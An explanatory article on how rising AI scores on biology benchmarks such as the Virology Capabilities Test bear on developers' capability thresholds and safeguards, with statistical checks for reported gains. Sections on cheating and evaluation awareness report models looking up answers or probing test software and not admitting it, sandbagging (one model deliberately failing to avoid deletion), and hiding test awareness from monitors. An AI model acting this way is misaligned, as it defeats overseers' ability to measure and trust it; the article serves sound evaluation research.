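# Biology benchmark gains and AI deployment thresholds

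## Biology benchmarks and deployment thresholds: the basics

A biology benchmark is a fixed set of biology questions or tasks that testers give to AI models and score the same way for every model. The companies that build the most capable models, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, run several of these benchmarks before releasing a new model. They do this partly because biology is dual-use, meaning the knowledge that helps a researcher make a vaccine can also help someone make a weapon.

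Each of these three companies has a safety framework, a published policy on how it tests its models for severe risks and how it responds to the results. The frameworks contain capability thresholds, which describe levels of ability at which the company believes a model needs stronger safeguards. Safeguards are measures that limit misuse of a deployed model, such as training it to refuse certain requests, filtering its inputs and outputs, checking who its users are, or restricting access.

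Scores have risen with almost every generation of models, so the companies repeatedly have to decide whether a new model is still below the threshold or needs more protection before release. A benchmark percentage cannot settle this alone, because a threshold describes what people could do with the model's help, and the three companies' biology thresholds contain no benchmark scores. Someone has to infer from the score what people could do, and most of the dispute over rising scores is about that inference.

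### The Virology Capabilities Test

SecureBio, an American research group that works on preventing pandemics, built the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) and published it with the Center for AI Safety in April 2025. SecureBio describes the work in *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*. The developers wanted to measure the practical know-how that exam-style tests miss, which virologists pick up at the bench and pass on in lab meetings and hallway conversations.

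SecureBio recruited virologists with at least a year of graduate-level research experience (the average was just under six years) and asked them for problems from their own laboratory work. The 68 contributors produced more than 500 questions. Other experts reviewed and edited each question without knowing who had written it. Non-experts then tried to answer the questions with the help of a web search, and SecureBio removed any they could answer. That left 322 questions, of which 221 include an image and 101 are text only. A typical question describes an experiment that has gone wrong or given an unclear result, and the person or model answering has to work out the cause or choose the next step. The questions concentrate on methods with dual-use potential and closely related ones. SecureBio left out general molecular biology and a small amount of virology that it judged too hazardous for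 a test.

Testers can pose such questions in an open-answer form, graded against a rubric, or in a multiple-response form, in which, as SecureBio explains, the model must select all the correct answers. Multiple response is much stricter than ordinary multiple choice. With five statements to accept or reject, there are 32 possible combinations, so a guesser would score about 3%, compared with 25% on an exam with four options and one right answer. A VCT score that looks low therefore reflects better performance than the same score would on most tests.

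The expert baseline is the score of human specialists on the same benchmark. For the VCT it is 22.1%. SecureBio gave each virologist questions from the areas they had named as their own strengths, and let them use the internet.

OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% on the whole benchmark in April 2025, about twice the expert baseline. Each virologist had answered a different set of questions, so SecureBio also compared o3 with each of them on the questions that person had answered. o3 outscored 94% of them.

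Practising virologists did badly on questions from their own field. SecureBio's explanation is that each answer in the key is a consensus among a few virologists, and individual experts were worse than expected at finding that consensus. Models have read papers, patents and forum posts from across the field, and they seem to reproduce its common view. On this account, o3 resembles a well-read colleague who can advise on any technique, which is useful in a laboratory but narrower than being a better virologist. SecureBio also states that the VCT does not measure hazard as such. It covers standard methods that researchers use every day for beneficial work, and the inference to misuse rests on the fact that advice on a technique is equally useful for good and bad purposes.

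SecureBio addresses the objection that a novice would not know enough to ask such detailed questions. It replies that tutorials, manuals and the same AI models can bring a beginner to the point of getting stuck, and that the VCT covers the problems on which virologists expect people without experienced guidance to fail. This is plausible, but it is a claim about how beginners behave, which a question-and-answer benchmark does not test.

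### LAB-Bench, WMDP and ABC-Bench

Many companies' reports include two older question-and-answer benchmarks alongside the VCT. LAB-Bench, from the research organisation FutureHouse, uses multiple-choice questions to test whether a model would make a useful assistant in biology research. The questions cover laboratory protocols, handling biological sequences, cloning and reading figures. The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) tests textbook-style hazardous knowledge with 1,273 multiple-choice questions on biology and 408 on chemistry. It was designed largely to aid "unlearning", the removal of dangerous knowledge from a model after training.

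In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?* (2025), Anson Ho and Arden Berg of the research group Epoch AI judged the VCT substantially more informative about real-world risk than LAB-Bench or WMDP. They objected that LAB-Bench's protocol questions test whether models can spot errors inserted into published protocols, when a person with bad intentions could simply look up the correct version. Many of WMDP's questions struck them as science-quiz material.

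The scores reflect this difference in difficulty. *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* (2025), an AI Frontiers commentary that accompanied the release of the VCT, reports that OpenAI's o1 scored around 87% on WMDP, compared with 60% for human experts. On the protocol questions of LAB-Bench, o3 scored 78% and experts 79%. Whether models appeared far ahead of experts or level with them therefore depended on the benchmark.

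These three benchmarks test answers, whereas the Agentic Bio-Capabilities Benchmark (ABC-Bench) tests finished work. Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues (2026) gave each model an environment in which it could write and run code, use biology software and, in some tasks, search the web. The three tasks all combine biology with programming: designing DNA to a specification, solving a dual-use problem in sequence design, and writing instructions for a laboratory robot. A program checks the product against fixed criteria, so no human has to grade it.

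For the expert baseline, Liu and colleagues recruited biologists with a doctorate or equivalent industry experience, plus at least two years of Python programming. Each had up to five hours per task and could not use AI. Their mean scores on the three tasks were 33%, 22% and 20%. All eight models beat the median expert on every task, although some models declined so many attempts at certain tasks that their scores on those tasks are uncertain. The models did best where published methods exist and worst on the dual-use design task, which has no published recipe.

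That baseline warrants caution because only nine to thirteen people attempted each task, and some of the experts' mistakes were errors of programming logic rather than biology, so part of the models' lead reflects their skill at writing code. However, Liu and colleagues also tested the robot task on a real robot, a physical check that few other biology benchmarks have. In three experiments with harmless material, OpenAI's o4-mini-high wrote the robot's scripts, a human assistant passed the error messages back to the model, and all three runs produced the intended DNA.

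### What a score can and cannot rule out

Uplift is how much better people do at a task with a model than with other resources, such as the internet. Deployment thresholds depend on uplift, which an ordinary benchmark does not measure because it tests only the model. Measuring uplift requires an uplift trial, an experiment that compares people who have a model with people who do not.

A benchmark is saturated when models score so high that it no longer separates them. This can happen well below 100% if some answers in the key are open to dispute, and SecureBio found a few VCT questions on which models consistently disagreed with the experts' key. In June 2025, Ho and Berg found that most public multiple-choice benchmarks for biological risk had saturated quickly, including WMDP and the relevant parts of LAB-Bench, but that the VCT had not. In late 2026, SecureBio's public dashboard shows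 the leading models above the expert baselines, with their scores still rising. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had already reached 52.0% on the VCT in April, higher than every expert who took it.

A low score on a rule-out test is good evidence that a model is below a capability threshold, while a high score on a rule-in test is good evidence that a model has crossed it. Ho and Berg argue that the public benchmarks work only as rule-out tests, because a model that fails them probably adds little risk, but the risk from a model that passes them is highly ambiguous. Similarly, a person who cannot name the parts of an engine is unlikely to be able to rebuild one, but many people who can name the parts could not rebuild one either.

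The ambiguity arises because written questions can't test the manual part of laboratory skill, which comes only with practice, and because a weapon also requires equipment, materials and a workspace, all of which are expensive and hard to acquire without attracting notice. Sceptics of AI-driven biological risk rely on both points. Ho and Berg partly accept them, but reply that many people already have access to laboratories and that much tacit knowledge can be put into words. They conclude that existing tests give no strong evidence that models can enable amateurs to build biological weapons, but can no longer rule it out.

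As long as a model scored below experts on the VCT, its developer could cite the result as a reason to release it with ordinary protections. Once models outscored the experts, developers could no longer use the test this way, but a high score still did not prove that a model was dangerous.

### Capability thresholds and the safeguards they trigger

The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* compares several ways to set a threshold for an AI model. The forum is an industry body whose members include all three companies. A developer could base the threshold on the computing power used in training, which is easy to measure but a poor guide to danger. It could use the probability and size of harm, which is what everyone cares about but nobody can yet estimate reliably. It could also describe a scenario of harm and ask how much the model would help to bring it about. Most companies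 have settled on a described level of ability, as a compromise between what they can measure and the risk they care about.

Below are condensed versions of the three companies' biology thresholds. All three also cover chemical weapons, and Google DeepMind's level covers radiological and nuclear weapons as well (the four categories are together called "CBRN").

| Threshold | What the model can do | Compared with | Date of wording |
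|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, CB-1 | Significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and use weapons that could do catastrophic damage | Not specified | July 2026 |
| Anthropic, CB-2 | Replace scarce expertise, so that a well-resourced team could develop and use a novel weapon of catastrophic potential without recruiting a world-leading specialist | For example, a world with only the best AI models of 2023 | July 2026 |
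| OpenAI, High | Give novices with a basic relevant background meaningful help that enables them to create known threats | Tools available in 2021 | April 2025 |
| OpenAI, Critical | Enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat, or, with equipment attached, carry out the whole production of a threat without human intervention | Not specified | April 2025 |
| Google DeepMind, CBRN uplift level 1 | Significantly assist an actor with few resources, so that the actor's ability to cause a mass-casualty event rises substantially | Not specified | As of May 2025; definitions revised since |

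CB-1, High and Google DeepMind's level express nearly the same idea, that a model should not enable people with little training or few resources to make a weapon. The Frontier Model Forum found slight variations of this idea in the frameworks of Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, and treats it as the industry's consensus. CB-2 and Critical concern people who already have skill or money, and weapons that do not yet exist. Anthropic specifies that CB-2 refers to consequences comparable to those of COVID-19 or worse.

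These definitions depend on the words "significantly", "meaningful" and "substantially", and no company has attached a number to them. The forum concedes that developers must use judgement and that their judgements may not be comparable. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) adds that companies often rely on internal tests, which makes it hard for outsiders to check whether a model has crossed a threshold.

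The column on comparisons matters a great deal when models improve quickly. If a company measures each new model against whatever else is available at the time, including last year's models, every release adds only a little and none crosses the threshold, even if the total help available to a novice has grown enormously. A fixed reference year prevents this, but in the forum's view a baseline from 2021 or 2023 may become too rigid as the world changes.

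All three companies have revised their policies since first publishing them. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), issued in July 2026, changed the threshold for automated AI research and some reporting rules, but neither biology threshold. The latest substantive change to the biology thresholds came on May 26, when Anthropic (2026) revised the threshold for novel weapons to fit the threat it had in mind more closely.

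OpenAI's current definitions come from its *Preparedness Framework* (2025). In a separate document on its legal duties, published in May 2026, OpenAI described the framework as still the foundation of its approach (OpenAI 2026). In August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical abilities in cybersecurity, and in September it restated the Critical level in terms that match those of 2025. Both announcements concerned hacking, not biology, but they show that OpenAI was still using the framework's levels in the second half of the year.

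Google DeepMind calls the thresholds in its *Frontier Safety Framework* "critical capability levels." In September 2025, it sharpened their definitions to single out the threats that warrant the most rigorous treatment (Google DeepMind, 2025). It updated the framework to version 3.1 on April 17, 2026. The table uses the May 2025 wording, which indicates the kind of ability at issue but may differ from the current text.

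Anthropic provides the clearest example of what happens when a model crosses a threshold. For models at CB-1, it commits to maintaining or improving a set of protections called ASL-3. These include classifiers, which are separate AI systems that screen conversations for dangerous content, with exemptions for users the company has vetted. They also include continual attempts by testers to break the protections, rewards for outsiders who succeed, and security controls against theft of the model. For models at CB-2, Anthropic promises protections at least as strong across a wider range of uses. It also commits to identifying the most worrying routes to such a weapon and sharing policy recommendations on them with governments.

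The forum advises companies against taking such a step, or deciding not to, on the basis of one test result. A single evaluation is unlikely to show beyond doubt that a model has crossed a threshold, so the decision should rest on several kinds of evidence. The forum adds that nobody yet knows which combination is enough.

### Two readings of the question

There are two questions about whether rising biology scores should change how a company deploys a model. The first is whether a higher score shows that the model has crossed an existing threshold and needs the stronger safeguards tied to it. The second is whether fast improvement is itself a reason to act before a model reaches the threshold, or to move the threshold.

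How much a benchmark gain matters depends on the question. Suppose a model scores 50% on a benchmark and its predecessor scored 40%. Whether the new model has crossed the threshold depends only on what people can do with it, so the answer would be the same if the predecessor had scored 49%. But the ten-point gain matters a great deal when deciding whether to act early, because it bears on how soon a later model will reach the threshold and whether the safeguards will be ready by then.

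When the VCT appeared, a commentary in AI Frontiers argued that companies should act early because robust safeguards take months to build. A company has to decide which questions a model should refuse, create examples to train it on, test filters and install them in every product. If it starts only after a test shows that the model is dangerous, hundreds of millions of people can use the model in the meantime. The commentary also made the much stronger claim that public access to such models raises biological risk by orders of magnitude, which assumes that skill at answering questions carries over to the laboratory. The argument for acting early assumes only that crossing the threshold is a serious possibility and that safeguards are slow to build.

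Google DeepMind has built a version of early action into its policy. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis of the April 2026 revision, describes the "tracked capability levels" the company now has in some domains. These prompt assessment and proportionate safeguards once a risk becomes significant, before the model reaches a critical level. The trigger is still a level of ability, though a lower one, and does not depend on how fast the model is improving.

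Anthropic will treat its threshold for automated AI research as crossed if, among other conditions, AI progress runs at double its earlier rate. Anterola and colleagues likewise base their threshold for AI research on the rate of progress, but they base the one for biology on expected harm. The thresholds differ because faster AI research could bring on every other danger faster than anyone can respond, whereas the harm in biology comes from what a person can do with a given model, however long it took to develop.

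Fast progress in biology is therefore mainly an argument about timing. To move the threshold as well, a company needs a reason to think it was in the wrong place. One reason, given by AI Frontiers, is that some companies had begun to set their levels of concern so high that a real virologist, who certainly has the skill to do harm, would fall below them. Anthropic's May 2026 revision had a different reason. A year earlier, its upper threshold concerned help for moderately resourced state weapons programmes. It now concerns a well-funded team that lacks one of the world's few hundred leading specialists.

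## Checking that a higher score means a more able model

A company has to know that a higher score reflects greater ability before it can ask whether a model has crossed its threshold, or how soon the next one will. Scores also change for other reasons. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, released on November 17, 2026, is a useful example because the gain was small and an outside group measured it. In SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), the model scored about 61% on the VCT, roughly three percentage points above the earlier GPT-6 Astra.

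### Chance

The VCT's 322 questions are a sample of the practical problems that come up in virology. Another 322 questions of the same standard would have given each model a somewhat different score, and the standard error measures how large that difference typically is. When a model gets a share *p* of *n* questions right, the standard error is

√(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

The standard error of GPT-6.2 Astra's score is √(0.61 × 0.39 / 322), or about 2.7 points. For GPT-6 Astra, which scored 58%, it is about 2.8. The standard error of the difference between the two scores is √(2.7² + 2.8²), or 3.9 points, so the three-point gain is less than one standard error. Two equally able models would show a gap of at least three points more than four times in ten. By the usual convention, a gain must be about twice its standard error, or nearly eight points here, for chance to be an unlikely explanation.

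This calculation is too pessimistic because it treats the models as if they had taken different tests. They answered the same questions, so an unusually hard set would have lowered both scores. A more sensitive method counts the questions the new model gained (right where the old one was wrong) and the questions it lost. Only those questions carry information about the difference. If *b* is the number gained and *c* the number lost, the standard error is √(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)² / *n*) / *n*.

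Three points on the VCT is about ten questions. The table shows three hypothetical ways a model could be ten questions ahead.

| Questions gained | Questions lost | Standard error of the gain | Gain divided by standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 82 | 72 | 3.9 points | 0.8 |
| 35 | 25 | 2.4 points | 1.3 |
| 13 | 3 | 1.2 points | 2.5 |

The first row is roughly the case where the two models' successes are unrelated, and its result matches the simple calculation. Models from the same company probably fail on many of the same questions, so a row further down the table is likely to be closer to the truth. In the last row, the same three-point difference would be fairly good evidence of improvement. The two total scores aren't enough to determine which row applies.

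Running the test many times removes only part of the uncertainty in a score. SecureBio runs each model through the VCT at least ten times and averages the results, and it reported a score of 52.0% ± 0.3% for GPT-5.5. A margin that narrow can only describe how much the score varies when the model takes the same test again. By the formula above, the choice of questions adds up to 2.8 points of uncertainty, or somewhat less because averaging removes some of the luck on individual questions. More runs would narrow the 0.3-point margin further, but reducing the remaining uncertainty would require more questions.

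A small gain on a small test may be due to chance. OpenAI's MedChemBench, a benchmark of reasoning in drug chemistry, has 99 problems. In OpenAI's *Can AI help scientists identify promising drug candidates?*, GPT-6.2 Astra earned 84.5% of the available credit and GPT-6 Astra earned 83.3%. The standard error of that difference could be as high as five points, so the 1.2-point gain is very weak evidence of progress. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, earned 58.2% on the same problems, about 26 points less than GPT-6.2 Astra, and chance can't plausibly explain a gap that large.

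Chance can make a gain look too large or too small. It more often exaggerates the gains people hear about, because a company or journalist with a dozen results to choose from tends to mention the one that rose most.

### Refusals

SecureBio tested four variants of GPT-6.2 Astra that used the same trained model and differed only in their safeguards. Their VCT scores ranged from about 59% to 62%, a difference as large as GPT-6.2 Astra's gain over GPT-6 Astra. If GPT-6.2 Astra's scores vary as little between runs as GPT-5.5's did, that variation would not explain the difference, so the safeguards may have affected the scores.

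Safeguards can change a model's score without changing its ability, most obviously through refusals. If testers mark refusals as wrong answers, a new version that refuses more will seem less able and one that refuses less will seem more able, even if the model's knowledge of biology is the same. SecureBio therefore reports refusal-corrected scores, which leave out the questions a model declined to answer. SecureBio notes that these scores do not describe the help users would get from the released product with its safeguards on.

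Another problem is that the correction may leave two models with scores on different sets of questions. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 refused over 90% of the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test (HPCT), which SecureBio modelled on the VCT to cover practical work with human pathogens of particular concern. SecureBio found that Opus 4's score on the few questions it answered was higher than the score of GPT-5.5, which had refused almost none. If Opus 4 declined the most technical questions, the ones it answered were probably easier. SecureBio puts a warning sign beside such results on its charts.

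The way refusals are scored can even determine whether a new version appears better or worse than its predecessor. On World-Class Biology (WCB), SecureBio's 96-question test of rare specialist knowledge, GPT-5.4 scored 57.2% and its successor GPT-5.5 scored 53.2% with refused questions excluded. But GPT-5.4 refused about 16% of the test, and GPT-5.5 about 5%. Marking refusals as wrong would put GPT-5.4 at about 48% and GPT-5.5 above 50%, so the newer model would appear better. Both calculations are correct, but the first measures accuracy on the questions each model answered and the second measures accuracy on the whole test.

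Testers can avoid most of this by comparing two versions only on questions that both answered. Better still, they can test a version without the safeguards. For some of its GPT-6.2 Astra tests, SecureBio had a "railfree" variant in which OpenAI had left out the biological safeguards.

Refusals are also not always complete. In SecureBio's protein-design tasks, GPT-5.5 sometimes announced a refusal, then offered an "alternative" that met many of the original requirements. On one task, the model earned marks even though every run contained a refusal. The refusal-corrected score excludes all such runs, so it can understate ability that is clear from the transcripts.

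### Leaked answers, shortcuts and cheating

Contamination occurs when a model's training data includes a benchmark's questions and answers. It inflates scores, and it can also inflate the gain between versions, because a later model's training data is more likely to include a test that came out in 2025. The usual sign is a score that rises on the published questions but not on new ones of the same kind.

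A shortcut is a clue in the question itself. If the correct statements in a multiple-response test tend to be longer or more carefully qualified than the false ones, a model can learn to pick them and score higher without understanding the virology any better. SecureBio describes VCT-v2, an updated version of its test, as more resistant to shortcuts.

GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 61% on both versions of the test, a gain of about three points on each. If the model had relied heavily on the shortcuts that SecureBio removed, it should have scored lower on VCT-v2, so these results are reasonable evidence that those shortcuts do not explain the gain. They are much weaker evidence that the gain was not due to chance, because VCT-v2 is a revision of the same test and the two results may depend on many of the same questions.

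The most reliable protection against leaked answers is to use results that nobody has published. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes OpenAI's description of Bio-Probe, an exploratory test built on 21 experimental results that seven academics obtained in 2025 or 2026 and have not yet made public. The model reads about an experiment and a hypothesis, then estimates the probability that the experiment supports the hypothesis. It cannot have memorised the outcomes, but 21 results are too few to give a precise score. If each answer were marked right or wrong, a score near 60% would have a standard error of about 11 points.

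Models that can use tools may also find answers during the test. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks, with 475 runs each, and all five cheated in some runs (Help Net Security, *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it*, 2026). Some models looked up answers online, and some probed the evaluation software for information. AISI treats its counts of cheating as lower bounds because its monitor may have missed cases.

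More capable models did not cheat more often. AISI attributes the differences mainly to how each company trained its model. A new version could therefore score higher without being more able, only because its training made it more likely to cheat. Asking a model whether it cheated is a poor check, since models admitted wrongdoing less than half the time. Testers have to read the records of what the model did, or repeat the test without internet access. These were hacking tests, but models have the same opportunity to cheat in any biology test that lets them browse the web and run code, though not when they answer the VCT from memory.

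### Changes in the test or the model

Comparing two published scores is risky if different people produced them. One tester may have used the whole VCT and another only its text questions, or only one may have allowed web search. The newer model may also have been set to reason for longer. Any of these differences can inflate or shrink the apparent gain, but extra tools and reasoning time usually go to the newer model and so inflate it. The expert baseline for the VCT has also changed slightly, from the 22.1% SecureBio published in 2025 to 21.6% in its 2026 chart.

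SecureBio deals with this on its public dashboard by putting every model through the same process with identical configurations. If a company's new result shows a jump over someone else's old one, but the jump disappears on the dashboard, it probably came from differences in test conditions.

The model can also change between testing and release. Epoch AI describes a case from cybersecurity in which some early comparisons found Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview about as good at hacking as GPT-5.5. Those comparisons were accurate for the earlier version of Mythos Preview that the testers had used, but the April 2026 version was much better. Several of the benchmarks were also close to saturation, which hid the remaining difference.

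### Elicitation

Elicitation is the effort testers make, through prompts, tools and computing budget, to bring out a model's full ability. Too little of it makes a model look weaker than it is. If testers reuse prompts and budgets that suited the old model, they may miss what the new one can do with more time and so understate the gain between the two. If they spend weeks on the new model but compare it with a hurried test of the old one, they will overstate the gain.

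Anthropic's testing of Claude Mythos 5.1, a model it offers only to vetted users, drew this criticism. One test involved modelling and designing RNA sequences. Anthropic told human participants to spend no more than two to three hours on it, and gave the model two hours of tool use, a graphics processor and one million tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes). Outside reviewers priced those tokens at $50 and a specialist's time at $150 to $250 an hour. They estimated that the humans received 2 to 10 times the model's resources.

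The estimate is rough. Two to three hours at those wages would cost $300 to $750, which is 6 to 15 times the price of the tokens, so the reviewers presumably gave the model credit for its other resources. Spending is also an imperfect way to compare a person with a program. But the criticism does not depend on the exact ratio. Models often do better on hard tasks with a larger budget, and this task did not appear to be saturated, so Mythos 5.1 might have scored higher if its budget had been larger.

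The reviewers asked Anthropic to raise the budget, to publish how the score changes as the budget grows, or to justify the limit it chose. Publishing how the score changes would be the most informative. If the score levels off well before the limit, more computing would probably add little. If it is still rising at the limit, the reported figure is only a minimum. The reviewers nevertheless agreed with Anthropic that Mythos 5.1 was unlikely to have reached CB-2, the company's threshold for help with novel weapons. In its *System Card* (2026), Anthropic held that judgement "with some uncertainty."

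Time also limits elicitation. SecureBio received GPT-6.2 Astra on October 26, 2026 and delivered its preliminary findings four days later. OpenAI helped by suggesting ways to get the best performance from the model, but ordinary users and attackers will have months to find better ones.

### Evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it may be being tested. It distorts a biology score only if it changes how the model performs. The gain will look too small if the new version holds back during tests, and too large if it takes more care in tests than in ordinary use.

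Evaluation awareness is now very common in some settings. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) draws on the institute's pre-release model tests. In 96% of runs of one such test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings. Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2, which share an underlying model, also said they suspected an evaluation more often than other recent Claude models did. Anthropic says this makes their real-world behaviour harder to predict, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*.

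A model can consider that it might be in a test and still behave as it otherwise would. Anthropic tried to measure how often this awareness changes behaviour, using tools that read a model's internal states as well as its words. A judge model scored each transcript from 1 to 10, where 6 or more meant that awareness had shaped a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic says almost nothing about the direction or size of the change in behaviour. This is a good objection, and it applies more strongly to biology scores. The transcripts came from behavioural audits, so nobody can use the 43% to correct a result on the VCT.

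There is some evidence that models can hide ability. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), describes a model that worked out all the correct answers and then deliberately submitted a failing score to avoid deletion. This is called sandbagging. AISI found in 2025 that models could sometimes sandbag when prompted, but had no evidence of their attempting it spontaneously, according to *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026), a summary by the law firm CMS. Models have become more aware of tests since that finding. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists among its limitations that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

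Reading the model's written reasoning will not reliably reveal the problem. IAPS cites AISI tests in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed its awareness in only 2.3% of interactions. Its predecessor identified them 72% of the time and disclosed its awareness in 11% of interactions. A better check is to present the same questions twice, once as an exam and once as part of ordinary work, and see whether the score changes. Testers can also compare scores on hazardous-looking questions with scores on harmless ones of equal difficulty. A model that does much worse on the hazardous set, without refusing, may be holding back.

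### GPT-6.2 Astra's full results

SecureBio gave GPT-6.2 Astra five question-and-answer tests and two agentic ones, in which the model carries out a long task with tools.

| Test | What it covers | Result for GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| VCT | Practical virology | About 61%, up roughly three points on GPT-6 Astra |
| VCT-v2 | Practical virology, with fewer shortcuts | About 61%, up roughly three points |
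| HPCT | Practical work with human pathogens of concern | Modest rise |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test (MBCT) | Standard laboratory methods | Fall |
| WCB | Rare specialist knowledge | Fall |
| Advanced Screening Evasion | Whether an agent could defeat the checks on DNA orders | 69.8%, down from 72.8% (both railfree) |
| ReproBAIT | Rebuilding published biological AI tools from the scientific papers | 77.9% to 106.6% across tasks (railfree), above the published baselines in some cases |

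SecureBio concluded that the changes were mixed and did not amount to a distinct step up in biological capability. That seems right. Of the six tests with a comparison to an earlier model, scores rose on three and fell on three, and two of the rises came from versions of the same test. A report based on a single test could have shown either progress or decline, because the VCT score rose while the MBCT score fell.

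Falls in score should be read as cautiously as rises. WCB has so few questions that a single score can have a standard error of about five points, so a small drop there is very weak evidence that the model got worse. Alternatively, the model may have improved at practical virology, which the VCT and HPCT both cover, while getting worse in other areas. A question-by-question comparison would help to distinguish this from chance.

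OpenAI also invited two leading experts in pandemic science to test whether a version of the model without guardrails would produce sensitive, unpublished ideas about biological threats in response to simple prompts. In the verdict Turner quotes, they found the model weak at this and said it struggled to combine known concepts creatively. This doesn't support the idea of a sudden jump, but two people's judgement is limited evidence, and the verdict doesn't include a comparison with GPT-6 Astra.

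The lack of a clear gain is weak evidence of how capable the model already is. GPT-6.2 Astra far exceeded the median expert on all five of SecureBio's question-and-answer tests.

### A checklist for a reported gain

- **Chance:** Is the gain at least twice its standard error, preferably in a question-by-question comparison?
- **Other tests:** Did related benchmarks rise too, including any that the company did not put in its announcement?
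- **Refusals:** How much did each version refuse, and does the gain remain on the questions that both answered?
- **Leaks and cheating:** Does the gain hold on unpublished questions, and has anyone read the records of the test runs?
- **Conditions:** Did both versions have the same questions, tools and reasoning time, and is the tested model the one on release?
- **Elicitation:** Was the score still climbing when the budget ran out?
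- **Evaluation awareness:** Does the model score the same when the questions do not look like a test?

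## Measuring how fast scores rise and when speed matters

To measure how fast scores rise, researchers run many models, released over several years, through the same tests, because one comparison between two versions gives little idea of speed. For the historical baseline, Justen (2025), in *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks*, tested 27 models released between November 2022 and April 2025 on eight benchmarks of molecular biology, genetics, cloning, virology and biosecurity, with ten runs per benchmark.

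The best score on the text-only part of the VCT rose more than fourfold over that period. On three other tests, scores flattened well below 100%, which suggested to Justen that the tests were saturated and contained errors. Asking models to reason step by step made little difference. But the extended reasoning built into some newer models usually raised scores, so part of the trend comes from models using more computation on each answer.

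Scores on the full VCT can't rise fourfold again, because o3 already scored 43.8% and the maximum is 100%. Later gains therefore had to be smaller as multiples, and they are. The table shows the OpenAI models for which SecureBio has published VCT scores.

| Model | Date | VCT score |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | April 2025 | 43.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 52.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | June 2026 | About 54% |
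| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | About 61% |

Scores rose by about 0.7 points a month in the first year and 1.3 points a month in the next seven months. The apparent near doubling depends heavily on the GPT-5.5 result. If that score was 2.7 points too low, which is within the errors discussed earlier, the pace was the same throughout. The o3 figure also comes from the test's original publication, so the conditions may have differed. It is more certain that scores are still rising, as they are on SecureBio's dashboard, which covers more than three years, nine companies and over a dozen measures.

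AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, also shows scores rising, but on different tests. People with doctorates or equivalent experience scored 38% on AISI's open-ended biology questions. The best models went from 40% below that score in 2022 to 60% above it in 2025, or from about 23% correct to about 61%.

Models passed the experts on biology questions in early 2024, on written laboratory troubleshooting in mid-2024 and on troubleshooting from images in mid-2025. These dates are easy to understand, but they do not show how fast scores rose afterwards.

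### Why percentage points mislead

On AISI's biology troubleshooting questions, experts scored 44% and the best models scored about 83%, which is almost 90% higher. The largest possible lead over the experts is 127%, because no score can exceed 100%. A model that keeps improving at a steady pace will gain fewer and fewer points as it approaches that ceiling, so its progress will appear to slow on a chart of scores even though it hasn't.

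The log-odds scale corrects for this. The odds are the share of questions a model gets right divided by the share it gets wrong, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio:

log-odds = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*))

| Rise in score | Percentage points | Odds before and after | Rise in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22% to 44% | 22 | 0.28 to 0.79 | 1.0 |
| 85% to 95% | 10 | 5.7 to 19 | 1.2 |

The top row is roughly the gap between the VCT's expert baseline and o3's score. The bottom row is the larger gain in log-odds, although most people would call it a modest improvement and the top row a doubling. The reason is easier to see from the share of wrong answers, which falls from 78% to 56% in the top row and by two thirds, from 15% to 5%, in the bottom row.

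Log-odds have their own weakness near a perfect score, where a few questions change them a lot. On a 322-question test, five more right answers raise the log-odds by about 0.06 for a model that scores 50% and by about 0.4 for one that scores 95%. If the answer key has five mistakes, the stronger model's log-odds are nearly meaningless.

A larger gain in log-odds also doesn't necessarily mean a larger gain in danger, because danger depends on which questions the model has newly learned to answer. In *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, written for the research institute RAND, Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that many benchmark tasks no longer tell models apart, and that recent gains are concentrated in difficult tasks that researchers believe are relevant to real-world risk. Averaging over all tasks would dilute those gains with thousands of easy questions that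 every recent model gets right.

### How an index combines tests

Models eventually score near the maximum on any single test, so tracking their progress over a long period requires combining several tests. SecureBio's Bio Capabilities Index combines a model's results on several biosecurity benchmarks into one number. It uses the same method as the Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI's measure of general ability, which draws on 41 benchmarks.

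The method comes from educational testing, where examiners need to compare students who sat different papers. Epoch AI assigns each model a capability *C*, and each benchmark a difficulty *D* and a slope *α*. The model's expected score is

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*α*(*C* − *D*)))

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Rearranging the formula gives

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *α*(*C* − *D*)

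The left side is the log-odds, so the index assumes that log-odds rise in a straight line with capability.

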